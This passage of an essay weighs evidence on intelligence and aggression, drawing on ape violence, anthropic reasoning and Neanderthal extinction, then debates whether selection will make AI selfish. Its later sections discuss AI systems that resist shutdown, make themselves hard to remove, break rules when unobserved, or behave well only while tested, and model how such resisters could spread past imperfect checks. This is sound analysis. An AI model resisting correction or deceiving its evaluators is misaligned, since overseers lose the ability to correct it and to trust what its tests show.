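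Hare, whose self-domestication hypothesis predicts less aggression in bonobos, accepted that parts of the hypothesis need refining. But he told The New York Times (2024) that the main contrast remained: "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't."

### Recent deaths among apes

An infant's death at Kokolopori in August 2024 slightly complicated that contrast. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how four females and a male chased and attacked Rose, a female from a neighbouring community. Fifteen minutes later, a juvenile from the attackers' community was carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter. The juvenile's adolescent brother took the infant, dragged her along the ground and dropped her. The siblings' mother, one of the attackers, then carried the infant until the infant died the next day.

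Gareta García and colleagues doubt that this was infanticide. Nobody saw the attackers harm the infant directly, and the female who carried her seemed to be caring for her, even moving her towards a nipple. The researchers think the death was a by-product of the attack. The death shows that encounters between bonobo communities can turn deadly, but the attack was very different from a chimpanzee raid.

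*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the largest known chimpanzee community, at Ngogo, split permanently. Its members had lived together for the first two decades of research, began to polarise in 2015 and had formed two separate groups by 2018. One group then repeatedly attacked the other. At least 24 chimpanzees have died in the attacks, including seven adult males, according to the University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026).

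The victims were the attackers' former companions, so chimpanzees don't direct this kind of violence only at strangers. The change took a few years, which is much too short for their intelligence to evolve. The cause must lie in their relationships, their numbers or their surroundings.

Killing can also benefit the group that does it. The Ngogo chimpanzees had earlier killed many of their neighbours and expanded their territory. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025) reports that females then had more young and more of their infants survived, probably because they had more food and faced less danger from neighbours. This evidence comes from one community, but it fits the idea that chimpanzees attack when the gains are large and the risks small.

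### What the pair can settle

Chimpanzees and bonobos provide only one evolutionary contrast, however many individuals researchers study. That is enough to cast serious doubt on the claim that ape-level intelligence must lead to frequent killing, but not to show what intelligent animals usually do.

The records are good evidence that bonobos kill less often than eastern chimpanzees, but they don't rule out occasional killing. If a bonobo community killed once every 50 years on average, researchers would still have a 16% chance of seeing no killings in 92 years of observation.

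Comparing chimpanzees and bonobos also leaves our own history unclear. Humans carry out lethal raids, as chimpanzees do, but also have peaceful contact between groups, as bonobos do. Wilson said in the University of Minnesota's *belligerent bonobos* that our common ancestor was probably "really different" from all three species. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* notes that chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers kill members of other groups at similar rates, but that nobody knows whether they inherited this behaviour or evolved it separately. If they inherited it, chimpanzee and human raids count as one case of the behaviour evolving instead of two.

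### War without large brains

Conflict between groups occurs "from primates to ants" (Morris-Drake, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022, *Variation between species, populations, groups and individuals in the fitness consequences*). Ant colonies fight their neighbours over food and territory, sometimes with heavy losses, although an ant's brain is smaller than a pinhead. A worker can respond to the smell of a foreign colony and to signals from its nestmates, so no ant has to plan the battle.

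Ants largely avoid the mental demands that Tooby and Cosmides attributed to fighting in groups. In most species, workers have few or no offspring of their own, and they fight beside close relatives. By Hamilton's rule, a worker's death can therefore be a small loss compared with the benefit to the colony. An individual chimpanzee or human has more to lose, and so has more reason to wait until its side outnumbers the enemy.

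Intelligence may matter more for organised killing among animals whose interests conflict.

### The missing test

The two studies by Gómez and his colleagues and the one by Majolo and colleagues did not include brain size in their models. Cowl and Shultz included brain size but not killing. So none of the four studies tested whether species with larger brains kill more often, after controlling for ancestry, group life and territory.

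This is worth testing because, as Majolo and colleagues point out, killing an adult is easier for animals that can cooperate, choose a place for an ambush and judge how many attackers they need. If so, intelligence might greatly increase killing but have little effect on everyday quarrels. It might instead reduce killing if clever animals are better at avoiding ambushes or making peace.

A proper test would need separate rates of killing for infants and adults, and those are hard to obtain. If a community kills once every 50 years on average, researchers need about 150 years of observation to have a 95% chance of seeing a killing. They could watch ten communities for 15 years each, but few species have received that much attention. The test should also include crows, parrots and octopuses, because more monkeys would add few independent origins of intelligence.

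These studies also did not measure power-seeking or how animals treat other species. Treatment of other species matters for predictions about aliens and machines, because they would not be members of our species. No one has confirmed a case of bonobos deliberately killing one another, but bonobos do catch and eat other animals.

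## How being here to ask the question biases the record

A species can study its own past only if its lineage survived and evolved enough intelligence to do so. Our lineage is therefore not a random sample of those that might have become intelligent, and this could bias what we infer from our own history.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines this problem in an argument some philosophers and engineers had made about AI, that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, human engineers should soon manage it too. This assumes that intelligence is not extraordinarily hard to evolve. The paper compares the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce intelligence like ours with the possibility that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Either way, every civilisation that evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, so it isn't obvious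 that our own case favours either possibility.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to treat such evidence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Suppose you know these rules and then find that your room number is 10 or lower. What is the probability that the coin landed heads?

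Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, which here is everyone in the rooms. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, and the probability of heads becomes 100/101, or about 99%.

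If you also accept the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Your discovery then favours heads by 100 to 1, as before. The two factors cancel, and the probability of heads is 1/2.

The slides for Shulman's talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* distinguish self-sampling, which is about proportions, from self-indication, which is about absolute numbers. They describe a radio show that tosses a coin and phones one random number if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Supporters of self-indication think that existing is like getting the call. Critics can reply that you would have existed even if the show hadn't called,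 whereas no one was waiting to be selected for existence.

Self-sampling fits the idea that our existence alone can't show whether intelligence evolves easily. Self-indication, by contrast, favours easy intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, because that hypothesis predicts so many more civilisations. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence evolves easily, even if all the other evidence favoured hard intelligence by a trillion trillion to one. Many people find it suspicious that anyone could learn so much about the universe without observing it.

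*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* proposes multiplying the chance that a particular observer exists by the chance of being that observer among all who exist. With this method, our existence shows only that the universe was reasonably likely to contain at least one observer.

### Traits we could have evolved without

Under self-sampling, traits outside our own ancestry are better evidence than traits within it. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats and dolphins use to find their way by sound. Suppose we don't know whether it exists on 1% of planets with observers like us or on all of them. Finding it on Earth favours the second hypothesis by 100 to 1, because we could have evolved on a planet without it. Finding intelligence on Earth does not give us the same kind of evidence, because we could not have evolved on a planet without it.

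Humans could have evolved even if crows, elephants and octopuses had not become intelligent, so Shulman and Bostrom treat these animals as evidence that the path from very simple nervous systems to brains like theirs is not extremely hard. But whatever these animals share with us, such as neurons, could still have required luck. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that only an asteroid or comet within a narrow range of sizes could have caused the mass extinction that led to humans. Elephants may exist because of the same luck. It is also unclear whether evolution could build on a crow's brain to reach human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, whose methods beat people at chess but don't transfer easily to other tasks.

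The date of our arrival is evidence too. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. If civilisations usually evolved quickly, few would arrive this late, so intelligence is probably not very easy to evolve. But there can't have been a great many hard steps either, where a hard step is one that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence needs *n* such steps in a row, the share of successful planets that complete them by time *t*, out of a total habitable period *T*, is about

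(*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

With Earth's dates, this is 4.5/5.6, or 80%, for one hard step, about 22% for seven, and about 1% for 20. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there has probably been at most one hard step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that the first technological species on a planet may prevent others from evolving, so the absence of a second one on Earth may not show that this last stretch was hard. Humans have caused many extinctions and already occupy the niche that another advanced toolmaker would need. If this is typical, most civilisations will find no other technological species on their own planet, even where one could easily have evolved.

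The earlier estimate that about 14% of clever lineages develop advanced technology may be too low. If the first technological species always prevents a second, whichever lineage succeeded first would see that no others had.

### The same bias applied to aggression

Shulman and Bostrom discuss whether intelligence evolves, not how intelligent beings behave. This section applies their reasoning to aggression as an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

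Imagine 1,000 intelligent lineages, each on a different planet. We want to know whether all of them are aggressive or only half. Suppose an aggressive lineage has an 80% chance of becoming its planet's only technological species, perhaps because it drives out rivals, while a peaceful lineage has a 20% chance.

1. If all 1,000 lineages are aggressive, 800 become technological, and all 800 are aggressive.
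2. If half are aggressive, 400 of the 500 aggressive lineages and 100 of the 500 peaceful ones become technological. Of these 500 civilisations, 80% are aggressive.
3. Under self-sampling, the chance that our civilisation is aggressive is therefore 1 if all lineages are and 0.8 if half are. Our aggression favours "all" by 1/0.8, or 1.25 to 1.
4. Self-indication also takes account of the number of civilisations, which is 800 if all lineages are aggressive and 500 if half are. Our existence then favours "all" by 1.6 to 1, and 1.6 × 1.25 is 2.

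The ratio was 2 to 1 with no bias. Under self-sampling, our aggression is weaker evidence than that, because most civilisations would be aggressive even if half of all intelligent lineages were peaceful.

Now reverse the two chances, as if aggressive lineages tended to destroy themselves before they became technological.

| | Aggression helps (0.8 against 0.2) | Aggression hinders (0.2 against 0.8) |
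|---|---|---|
| Civilisations if all lineages are aggressive | 800, all aggressive | 200, all aggressive |
| Civilisations if half are | 500, of which 400 are aggressive | 500, of which 100 are aggressive |
| Self-sampling | 1/0.8 = 1.25 to 1 | 1/0.2 = 5 to 1 |
| Extra factor from self-indication | 800/500 = 1.6 | 200/500 = 0.4 |
| Both assumptions together | 1.25 × 1.6 = 2 to 1 | 5 × 0.4 = 2 to 1 |

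If aggression hinders success and many lineages are peaceful, peaceful civilisations will greatly outnumber aggressive ones. Our being aggressive would then be surprising, so it is stronger evidence that peaceful lineages are rare or absent. Someone who started at even odds would give "all" a probability of 83% if aggression hinders success and 56% if it helps. With both assumptions together, the probability is 67% whether aggression helps or hinders.

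More generally, if an aggressive lineage succeeds with probability *u* and a peaceful one with probability *v*, self-sampling gives a ratio of

1 + *v*/*u*.

Adding self-indication always gives 2, because there are twice as many aggressive civilisations if all lineages are aggressive, whatever *u* is.

Self-sampling also depends on the choice of reference class. The calculation treated us as a random technological civilisation. Treating us instead as a random draw from all 1,000 intelligent lineages would make the chance of being both technological and aggressive 0.8 if all lineages were aggressive and 0.4 if half were, which is again a ratio of 2 to 1. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* recommends a reference class at least as large as the group the question is about, which seems to favour this wider class. But it is debatable whether creatures that could never ask the question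 belong in the reference class.

### One surviving human species

Several other kinds of human lived at the same time as our species, and all are now extinct. If our ancestors killed them off, aggression may help a lineage become its planet's only technological species, which is the assumption behind the first set of numbers. The best-studied case is the Neanderthals, who disappeared from Europe about 40,000 years ago.

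Recent work suggests that Neanderthals could have disappeared without a war. In *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales*, Sawczuk (2026) describes a computer model of Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago, built by Marco Vidal-Cordasco of the University of Cantabria and two colleagues. They used past climates and animal populations to estimate how many people the land could support, then ran thousands of simulations with different numbers of modern humans. Neanderthals were much more likely to die out when modern humans became numerous and spread across the continent. This did not require direct clashes or better technology. According to the abstract of *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal*, an earlier version of the study, connections between groups were the key to keeping populations of both species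 stable.

Modern human groups may have been better connected than Neanderthal groups. A team led by the anthropologist Ariane Burke found that the areas best suited to Neanderthals were less well linked than those best suited to our species. Burke told ScienceAlert that networks between groups "act as a safety net", because groups can exchange information, form partnerships and use one another's territory in a crisis.

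The genetic evidence is harder to interpret. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* concludes that most late European Neanderthals descended from a population that began to diversify in southwestern France about 65,000 years ago, which left them genetically very similar. Their numbers then fell steeply between 45,000 and 42,000 years ago, according to the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences' *Late Neanderthals in Europe originated from a single population*, and isolation and low diversity may have contributed to their extinction. But Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, describes DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France shortly before Neanderthals went extinct. The DNA showed almost no sign of mating between close relatives, so inbreeding probably doesn't explain why that population died out. *A simple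 analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* explores another possibility, that small groups of modern humans kept arriving and gradually absorbed the Neanderthals by interbreeding.

None of this rules out killing, because a simulation can show that battles weren't necessary, but not that they never happened. Still, *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that nobody has substantiated claims of direct confrontation. Neanderthals and modern humans may not have met in some places. For *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, researchers simulated Neanderthal populations in Spain and Portugal, running each version of the model 1,000 times with slightly different settings. TerraDaily reports that in most of the project's simulations, the two species didn't overlap enough to interact.

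People's expectations can also bias the record. Peter Sahlins argues in an excerpt from his book *Neanderthals Among Us* that theories of Neanderthal extinction often reflect the fears of the societies that produce them ("News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties", Sahlins and Osborne, 2026).

If our ancestors took over the Neanderthals' land and food, they became dominant, but not necessarily through aggression. Peaceful contact among our ancestors' own groups may even have been part of their advantage. The Neanderthals' replacement is therefore weak evidence for the assumption that aggressive lineages succeed four times as often as peaceful ones. If the two kinds succeed equally often, the self-sampling ratio returns to 2 to 1.

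### Do only peaceful civilisations last?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought selection would work in the other direction. In his 1980 book *Cosmos*, he argued that a civilisation that has survived for a very long time must have learned to live with itself and others, so we would have little to fear from it.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that half of all new civilisations are aggressive, and that each century 10% of the remaining aggressive ones destroy themselves, compared with 1% of the peaceful ones. After 1,000 years, about 35% of the aggressive civilisations and 90% of the peaceful ones are left, so aggressive civilisations make up 28% of the survivors. After 5,000 years, they make up less than 1%.

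Sagan's argument works only if some civilisations are peaceful to start with, because otherwise every survivor would be aggressive. Self-destruction also removes only the civilisations that destroy themselves, so a species that keeps the peace at home and attacks outsiders could last for a very long time. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, generosity within groups and hostility between them spread together. Sagan's argument is therefore better evidence that old civilisations are peaceful among themselves than that they would be kind to us.

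We also can't use our survival so far to test whether aggressive civilisations rarely last, because we have had nuclear weapons for less than a century. The 5 to 1 ratio applies only if aggressive lineages usually fail before they reach our stage.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) considers whether general intelligence itself shortens a species' life, by comparing our brief history with that of species that have lasted much longer. It acknowledges that this comparison has a survivorship bias, because the living species in it are those that have avoided extinction so far. It also notes that rapid cultural change produces dangerous technologies but could help people manage them.

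Self-indication makes it look more likely that civilisations destroy themselves. We see no sign of alien civilisations, so something, called the Great Filter, must stop them from appearing or spreading. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, self-indication favours explanations on which there are many civilisations like ours but none spreads through space, for example because they almost always destroy themselves or because interstellar travel is practically impossible. Even if such explanations started with a combined probability of only 0.1%, self-indication could make them more likely than the view that intelligence is extremely rare. This reasoning does not show whether aggression is what destroys civilisations.

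### Catastrophes that would have removed us

If a disaster had wiped out our ancestors, we wouldn't be here to find the evidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads us to underestimate the danger from events such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars.

Let *P* be the chance of a huge eruption in a given period, and *Q* the chance that our lineage survives if one happens. Given that we are here, the probability that an eruption happened is

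*P* × *Q* / (1 − *P* + *P* × *Q*).

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The true chance is then 5.5 times the estimate from the historical record, and this ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates of the chance of events that nobody could survive if those estimates are based on the historical record.

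Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that this argument overlooks part of the evidence. If disasters were common, we probably wouldn't have survived this long, so our long survival is evidence that they are rare. Thomas shows that this evidence exactly offsets the bias.

Suppose geologists find one eruption in the last 11 periods, and we are comparing an eruption chance of 1/2 per period with one of 1/11. Each eruption again has a 0.1 chance of sparing our lineage.

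| Evidence | Which chance it favours |
|---|---|
| Our lineage survived all 11 periods | 1/11, by about 281 to 1 |
| Given that we survived, there was exactly one eruption | 1/2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

The overall result of 72 to 1 is the same as it would be if eruptions were harmless. However likely eruptions are, the single one we found had a 0.1 chance of sparing us, so this factor cancels. Someone who looked only at the second row would miss this and conclude that eruptions are much more common than the record suggests.

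Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives safely on Mars and learns everything about Earth's history. She could have discovered that an eruption had ended life on Earth, while Jack, who lives on Earth, could not. But both know how many eruptions Earth had and that life survived them. Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate, because it should depend on the evidence they have, not on evidence they might have had.

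The dispute also affects estimates of how often cosmic disasters happen. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* argues that Earth's survival alone can't show that such disasters are rare, so it uses the dates when planets formed. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. According to Thomas, this method puts the average time between disasters at at least 2.5 billion years, with 95% confidence. Treating our survival as ordinary evidence gives 4.5 billion years.

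*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar objection to the original claim, using an imagined catastrophe that kills nobody but may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. It adds that the supposed bias doesn't arise under the self-indication assumption either. Thomas accepts that his argument depends on a disputed view about when to match our beliefs to known chances. His criticism is strong, but it doesn't settle how we should reason from our own existence in general.

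One of Thomas's examples shows why the aggression case remains difficult. The survival of ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet is strong evidence about the diet if a researcher chose them at random when they were young, but weak evidence if the researcher sought them out at 100. Similarly, a Martian who picked our lineage before it became technological would count its success as evidence and get a ratio of 2 to 1. A Martian who searched the galaxy for a technological civilisation and then found us would get the self-sampling result. It is unclear which Martian's position is more like ours.

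The danger from human conflict raises the same issue, because a nuclear war that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. If Thomas is right, our survival since 1945 is still evidence that the risk is not very high, but the record is short. Even with a 1% risk every year, we would have had about a 44% chance of lasting this long.

### If nobody settles the dispute

Our aggression never counts against the claim that all intelligent lineages are aggressive, because 1 + *v*/*u* is always at least 1. It counts strongly in favour only if aggressive lineages are much less likely than peaceful ones to get as far as we have. Someone who uses self-sampling might think the two sets of invented numbers are equally likely. If half of all lineages were aggressive, they would then expect half of all civilisations to be aggressive, since the average of 80% and 20% is 50%, and the ratio would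 again be 2 to 1.

The choice of assumption also matters less once we have evidence from other lineages. Three independent aggressive lineages besides ours would still favour "all" over "half" by 8 to 1, provided that their behaviour had no effect on whether we evolved. Multiplying this by the two self-sampling results for humans would give a ratio between 10 and 40 to 1. If we started from even odds, the probability of "all" would then be between 91% and 98%, compared with 56% to 83% from humans alone. These animals are an imperfect sample because people have wiped out many species, perhaps especially dangerous ones. They also can't show how technological species behave.

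Arguments about costs and benefits, such as the one about when attacking pays, avoid the problem because they don't use our existence as evidence.

For natural disasters, researchers can also use evidence that the disasters wouldn't have erased. Ćirković and colleagues note that the Moon preserves craters much better than Earth does, though dating large numbers of them precisely was not yet possible when they wrote. Astronomers can also look for dangerous asteroids without relying on traces of past impacts.

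## Which class of cases AI systems belong to

Studies of crows or chimpanzees can support a prediction about machines only if machines belong in the same class as evolved animals. Choosing a class is difficult because, as Hájek (2007) explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, an event can usually be classified in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification.

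For example, suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. Its records give 20% for smokers her age and 4% for marathon runners her age. She belongs to both groups, and the records don't show which figure to use. Marathon runners who smoke would be a better match, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable figure, and if the insurer keeps adding details, the group will eventually contain only her.

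People usually treat the reference class problem as a problem for those who define probability as a frequency within a class. Hájek argues that other accounts of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief, have their own versions of the problem. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistics can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. That limit would apply to the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, which is an individual case.

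Arguments about AI mostly place it in one of four classes. Russell and Hinton compare advanced AI to an intelligent species meeting a less intelligent one, which suggests that people could lose control of their future. In *The selfish machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals, which have the traits their breeders want. Others see AI as a tool that does nothing until someone uses it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks compares AI to organisms that evolve freely and predicts that the most influential systems will be selfish.

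### The gorilla problem

Russell asks whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide. This supports the modest claim that control can pass to the more intelligent party.

The gorilla comparison doesn't support a prediction of hostility. Some people destroy gorillas' forests and others protect them, and both groups can do so because gorillas can't stop them. Boudry's reply, that natural selection shaped humans and gorillas but not machines, therefore mainly answers fears about motives. A machine with no desire to dominate could still end up making decisions that people's lives depend on.

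People's treatment of other mammals varies widely. Boudry acknowledges in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that our ancestors drove several large species to extinction in the late Pleistocene, which included the last ice age. Yet people and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals, according to *The selfish machine*, so cattle and pigs are far more numerous than they could be in the wild. People have killed wolves across much of their range but taken dogs almost everywhere, although the two are very close relatives. A gap in intelligence doesn't explain these differences, which depend more on whether an animal is useful, dangerous or in the way.

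Control over each of these thousands of species passed to the same more intelligent party, humans. Whatever gave people power over mammoths also gave them power over gorillas. Perfectly correlated cases count as only one under the formula for overlapping observations, however many species we include. One case favours "the more intelligent party always takes control" over "it does so half the time" by only 2 to 1.

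Elephants, dolphins and crows are more intelligent than most of the animals around them but don't control which of those species survive, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. Boudry and Friederich attribute human dominance especially to collective intelligence, the knowledge and skill that people build up together. If they are right, a machine that reasoned brilliantly but couldn't act in the world might not control anything.

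Hinton has said that less intelligent things don't have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. Hendrycks quotes this remark but describes an apparent exception, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that infects an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal can eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. People have also struggled to control things with no intelligence at all. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry points out that we have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. Viruses and bacteria are hard to eliminate because they copy themselves quickly and evolve, which is why some researchers worry about AI systems that could do the same.

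### Natural selection among machines

Natural selection doesn't require DNA. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, and Hendrycks argues that AI development will meet all of them:

1. **Variation.** Companies, armies and individuals want AI for different purposes, so there will be many systems with different goals and abilities.
2. **Retention.** New systems resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and designs. Systems may also imitate one another or design their successors. Exact copying isn't necessary.
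3. **Differential fitness.** People copy and imitate some systems more than others, so some kinds spread faster.

Web browsers, languages and car designs also meet these conditions. Hendrycks worries more about AI because AI agents can act for themselves, may eventually manage without people, and could compete with them.

He calls behaviour selfish if it helps spread an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. By his definition, an AI system that takes over a job and leaves someone unemployed has often behaved selfishly, even if it has no idea what a person is. He adds that selfishness need not involve power-seeking or self-preservation, since an agent might spread its information better by giving resources to its copies or sacrificing itself for them.

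Two of Hendrycks's examples show how selection could favour selfishness. In the first, a company uses two AI systems. One is easy to switch off, and the other is so entangled in daily operations that removing it would be disruptive. The entangled system is more likely to survive. In the second, one system must never break the law, while its rival must only avoid getting caught. The rival has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies may copy that system. Careful developers could build unselfish systems, but Hendrycks expects less careful competitors to overtake them. AI generations could also be very short, which would leave people little time to respond.

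Hendrycks supports the argument with the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let *z* be 1 for a system that resists being switched off and 0 for one that doesn't, and let *w* be the number of copies each system leaves. If the copies are accurate, the equation reduces to

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / (average *w*).

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when systems with the trait leave more copies than those without it. If there are equal numbers of both kinds, and resisters leave three copies each while the others leave one, the covariance is 0.5 and the average of *w* is 2. The share of resisters then rises by 0.25, from 50% to 75%. If people dislike resisters and copy the other kind three times as often, the covariance is −0.5 and the share falls to 25%.

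Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases. They show that selection will occur, but its direction depends on what makes some systems leave more copies.

### Breeding for docility

This is close to the main objection in *The selfish machine*. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, then draws a conclusion that is typical only of blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

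In the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest cases, many small variations arise without foresight, and offspring inherit them from only a few parents. AI development differs on each count. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, and companies borrow ideas from competitors, so one system can have many parents. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which systems to keep.

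Boudry and Friederich think AI is still thoroughly domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, and a dog that attacks people often loses its life or its chance to reproduce. House cats, by contrast, are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates.

They argue that the traits of a domesticated system depend on what its breeders want, and that most developers, customers and regulators want obedience. They don't claim that domesticated systems must be safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

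*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly expects selection for usefulness to make AI submissive, and even sycophantic. The danger, on this view, is that AI will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. Hendrycks also expects flattery, because a system that only appears useful can spread as well as one that is actually useful. We therefore can't use evidence of flattery to decide which side is right.

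Breeding doesn't remove every wild instinct. Boudry notes in his shorter version of *The selfish machine* that pigs and cattle still fight for their lives at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. AI systems have no wild ancestors to inherit such an instinct from, so they may be easier to domesticate in this respect.

### What competition does to the breeders

Hendrycks rejects the distinction between natural and artificial selection because he thinks the people doing the selecting have less choice than they appear to. A company that insists on a safer but less profitable system may lose to one that doesn't. If competition determines what people select, he regards the result as natural selection, even though people do the selecting.

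Boudry and Friederich reply that fierce competition can also make products safer. Airlines compete for passengers who value their safety, and flying has become much safer. Security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite predictions that competition between operators would erode standards.

They concede that AI is harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft because it has so many uses and even its developers don't fully understand how it works. But they point out that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genes. Their breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but they were still choosing the traits they wanted.

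The comparison with airlines is most convincing when customers suffer the harm and can see who caused it. Passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash. Customers would have less reason to avoid an AI system that served them well but harmed strangers, or one whose faults appeared only years later. Regulation or legal liability would then have to replace the pressure that customers put on companies.

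### An animal that understands its breeder

Deception is a more serious problem for the comparison with dogs. Hendrycks points out that Volkswagen programmed cars to reduce emissions during official tests and pollute more on the road. An AI system that could recognise a test might likewise behave well until its release. He adds that human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them, partly because some people behave badly only when they expect to get away with it.

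Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. They add that natural selection would have to increase selfishness over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no convincing reason to expect this. They accept that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe in some other way.

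The charge of circularity is fair, but it leaves open whether a little selfishness would spread if it came from elsewhere, such as a training error, a malicious user or the instrumental reasons that Bostrom described. A simple calculation shows what this would depend on. Suppose developers catch and discard a share *d* of the resisters in each generation. Each resister that escapes leaves 1 + *s* copies for every copy that an ordinary system leaves, perhaps because it is harder to remove. Resisters become more common when

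(1 − *d*)(1 + *s*) > 1,

which is the same as *d* < *s*/(1 + *s*). If *s* is 0.2, developers need to catch more than one resister in six to stop the trait from spreading. If *s* is 1, they need to catch more than half.

Small differences matter over many generations. If *s* is 0.2 and developers catch 10% of resisters, the ratio of resisters to ordinary systems grows by 8% each generation, and resisters go from 1% of the population to about half in 60 generations. If developers catch 30%, the ratio shrinks by 16% each generation. Imperfect tests can therefore be enough to make resisters rarer, but they favour the resisters that are best at passing them. Unless the tests keep improving, *d* will tend to fall.

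### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI". Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without their control. This closely matches Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral systems. Both groups agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree about how well breeding works and how close AI is to evolving without human control.

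Müller and his colleagues think the comparison with livestock is too reassuring. People bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which made them no harder to control. People select AI for intelligence, which may eventually remove the advantage that keeps breeders in charge. Boudry answers that programmers have spent decades improving chess computers, which are now far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. This shows that ability in one field need not bring a desire for power. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence because, as Boudry and Friederich note in their paper, chess programs have no information about what they are or how people trained them.

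Müller and colleagues and Boudry also disagree about what happens when many people can copy and modify a system. Müller and colleagues argue that a company may select for docility, while later users select for addictiveness or the ability to evade filters. They think this looks more like ecology than animal breeding. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers with different aims also produced crops and dogs. He compares a deliberately addictive AI system to a cigarette, which harms people because a company designed it to sell. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but a system that criminals bred to evade controls could still be very hard to stop.

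Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's other objection is that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that this limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but notes that dog breeders were in the same position until recently.

Missing a dangerous flaw in an AI system can do much more harm than missing one dangerous dog in a breeding program. If a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If people then give the system 100 million tasks, they should expect about 100 disasters.

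### How close AI is to going feral

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems would be a grave danger if they reproduced without supervision and competed for computing time or money. Blind selection would then favour the systems best at surviving and copying themselves, including those that resisted people's attempts to remove them.

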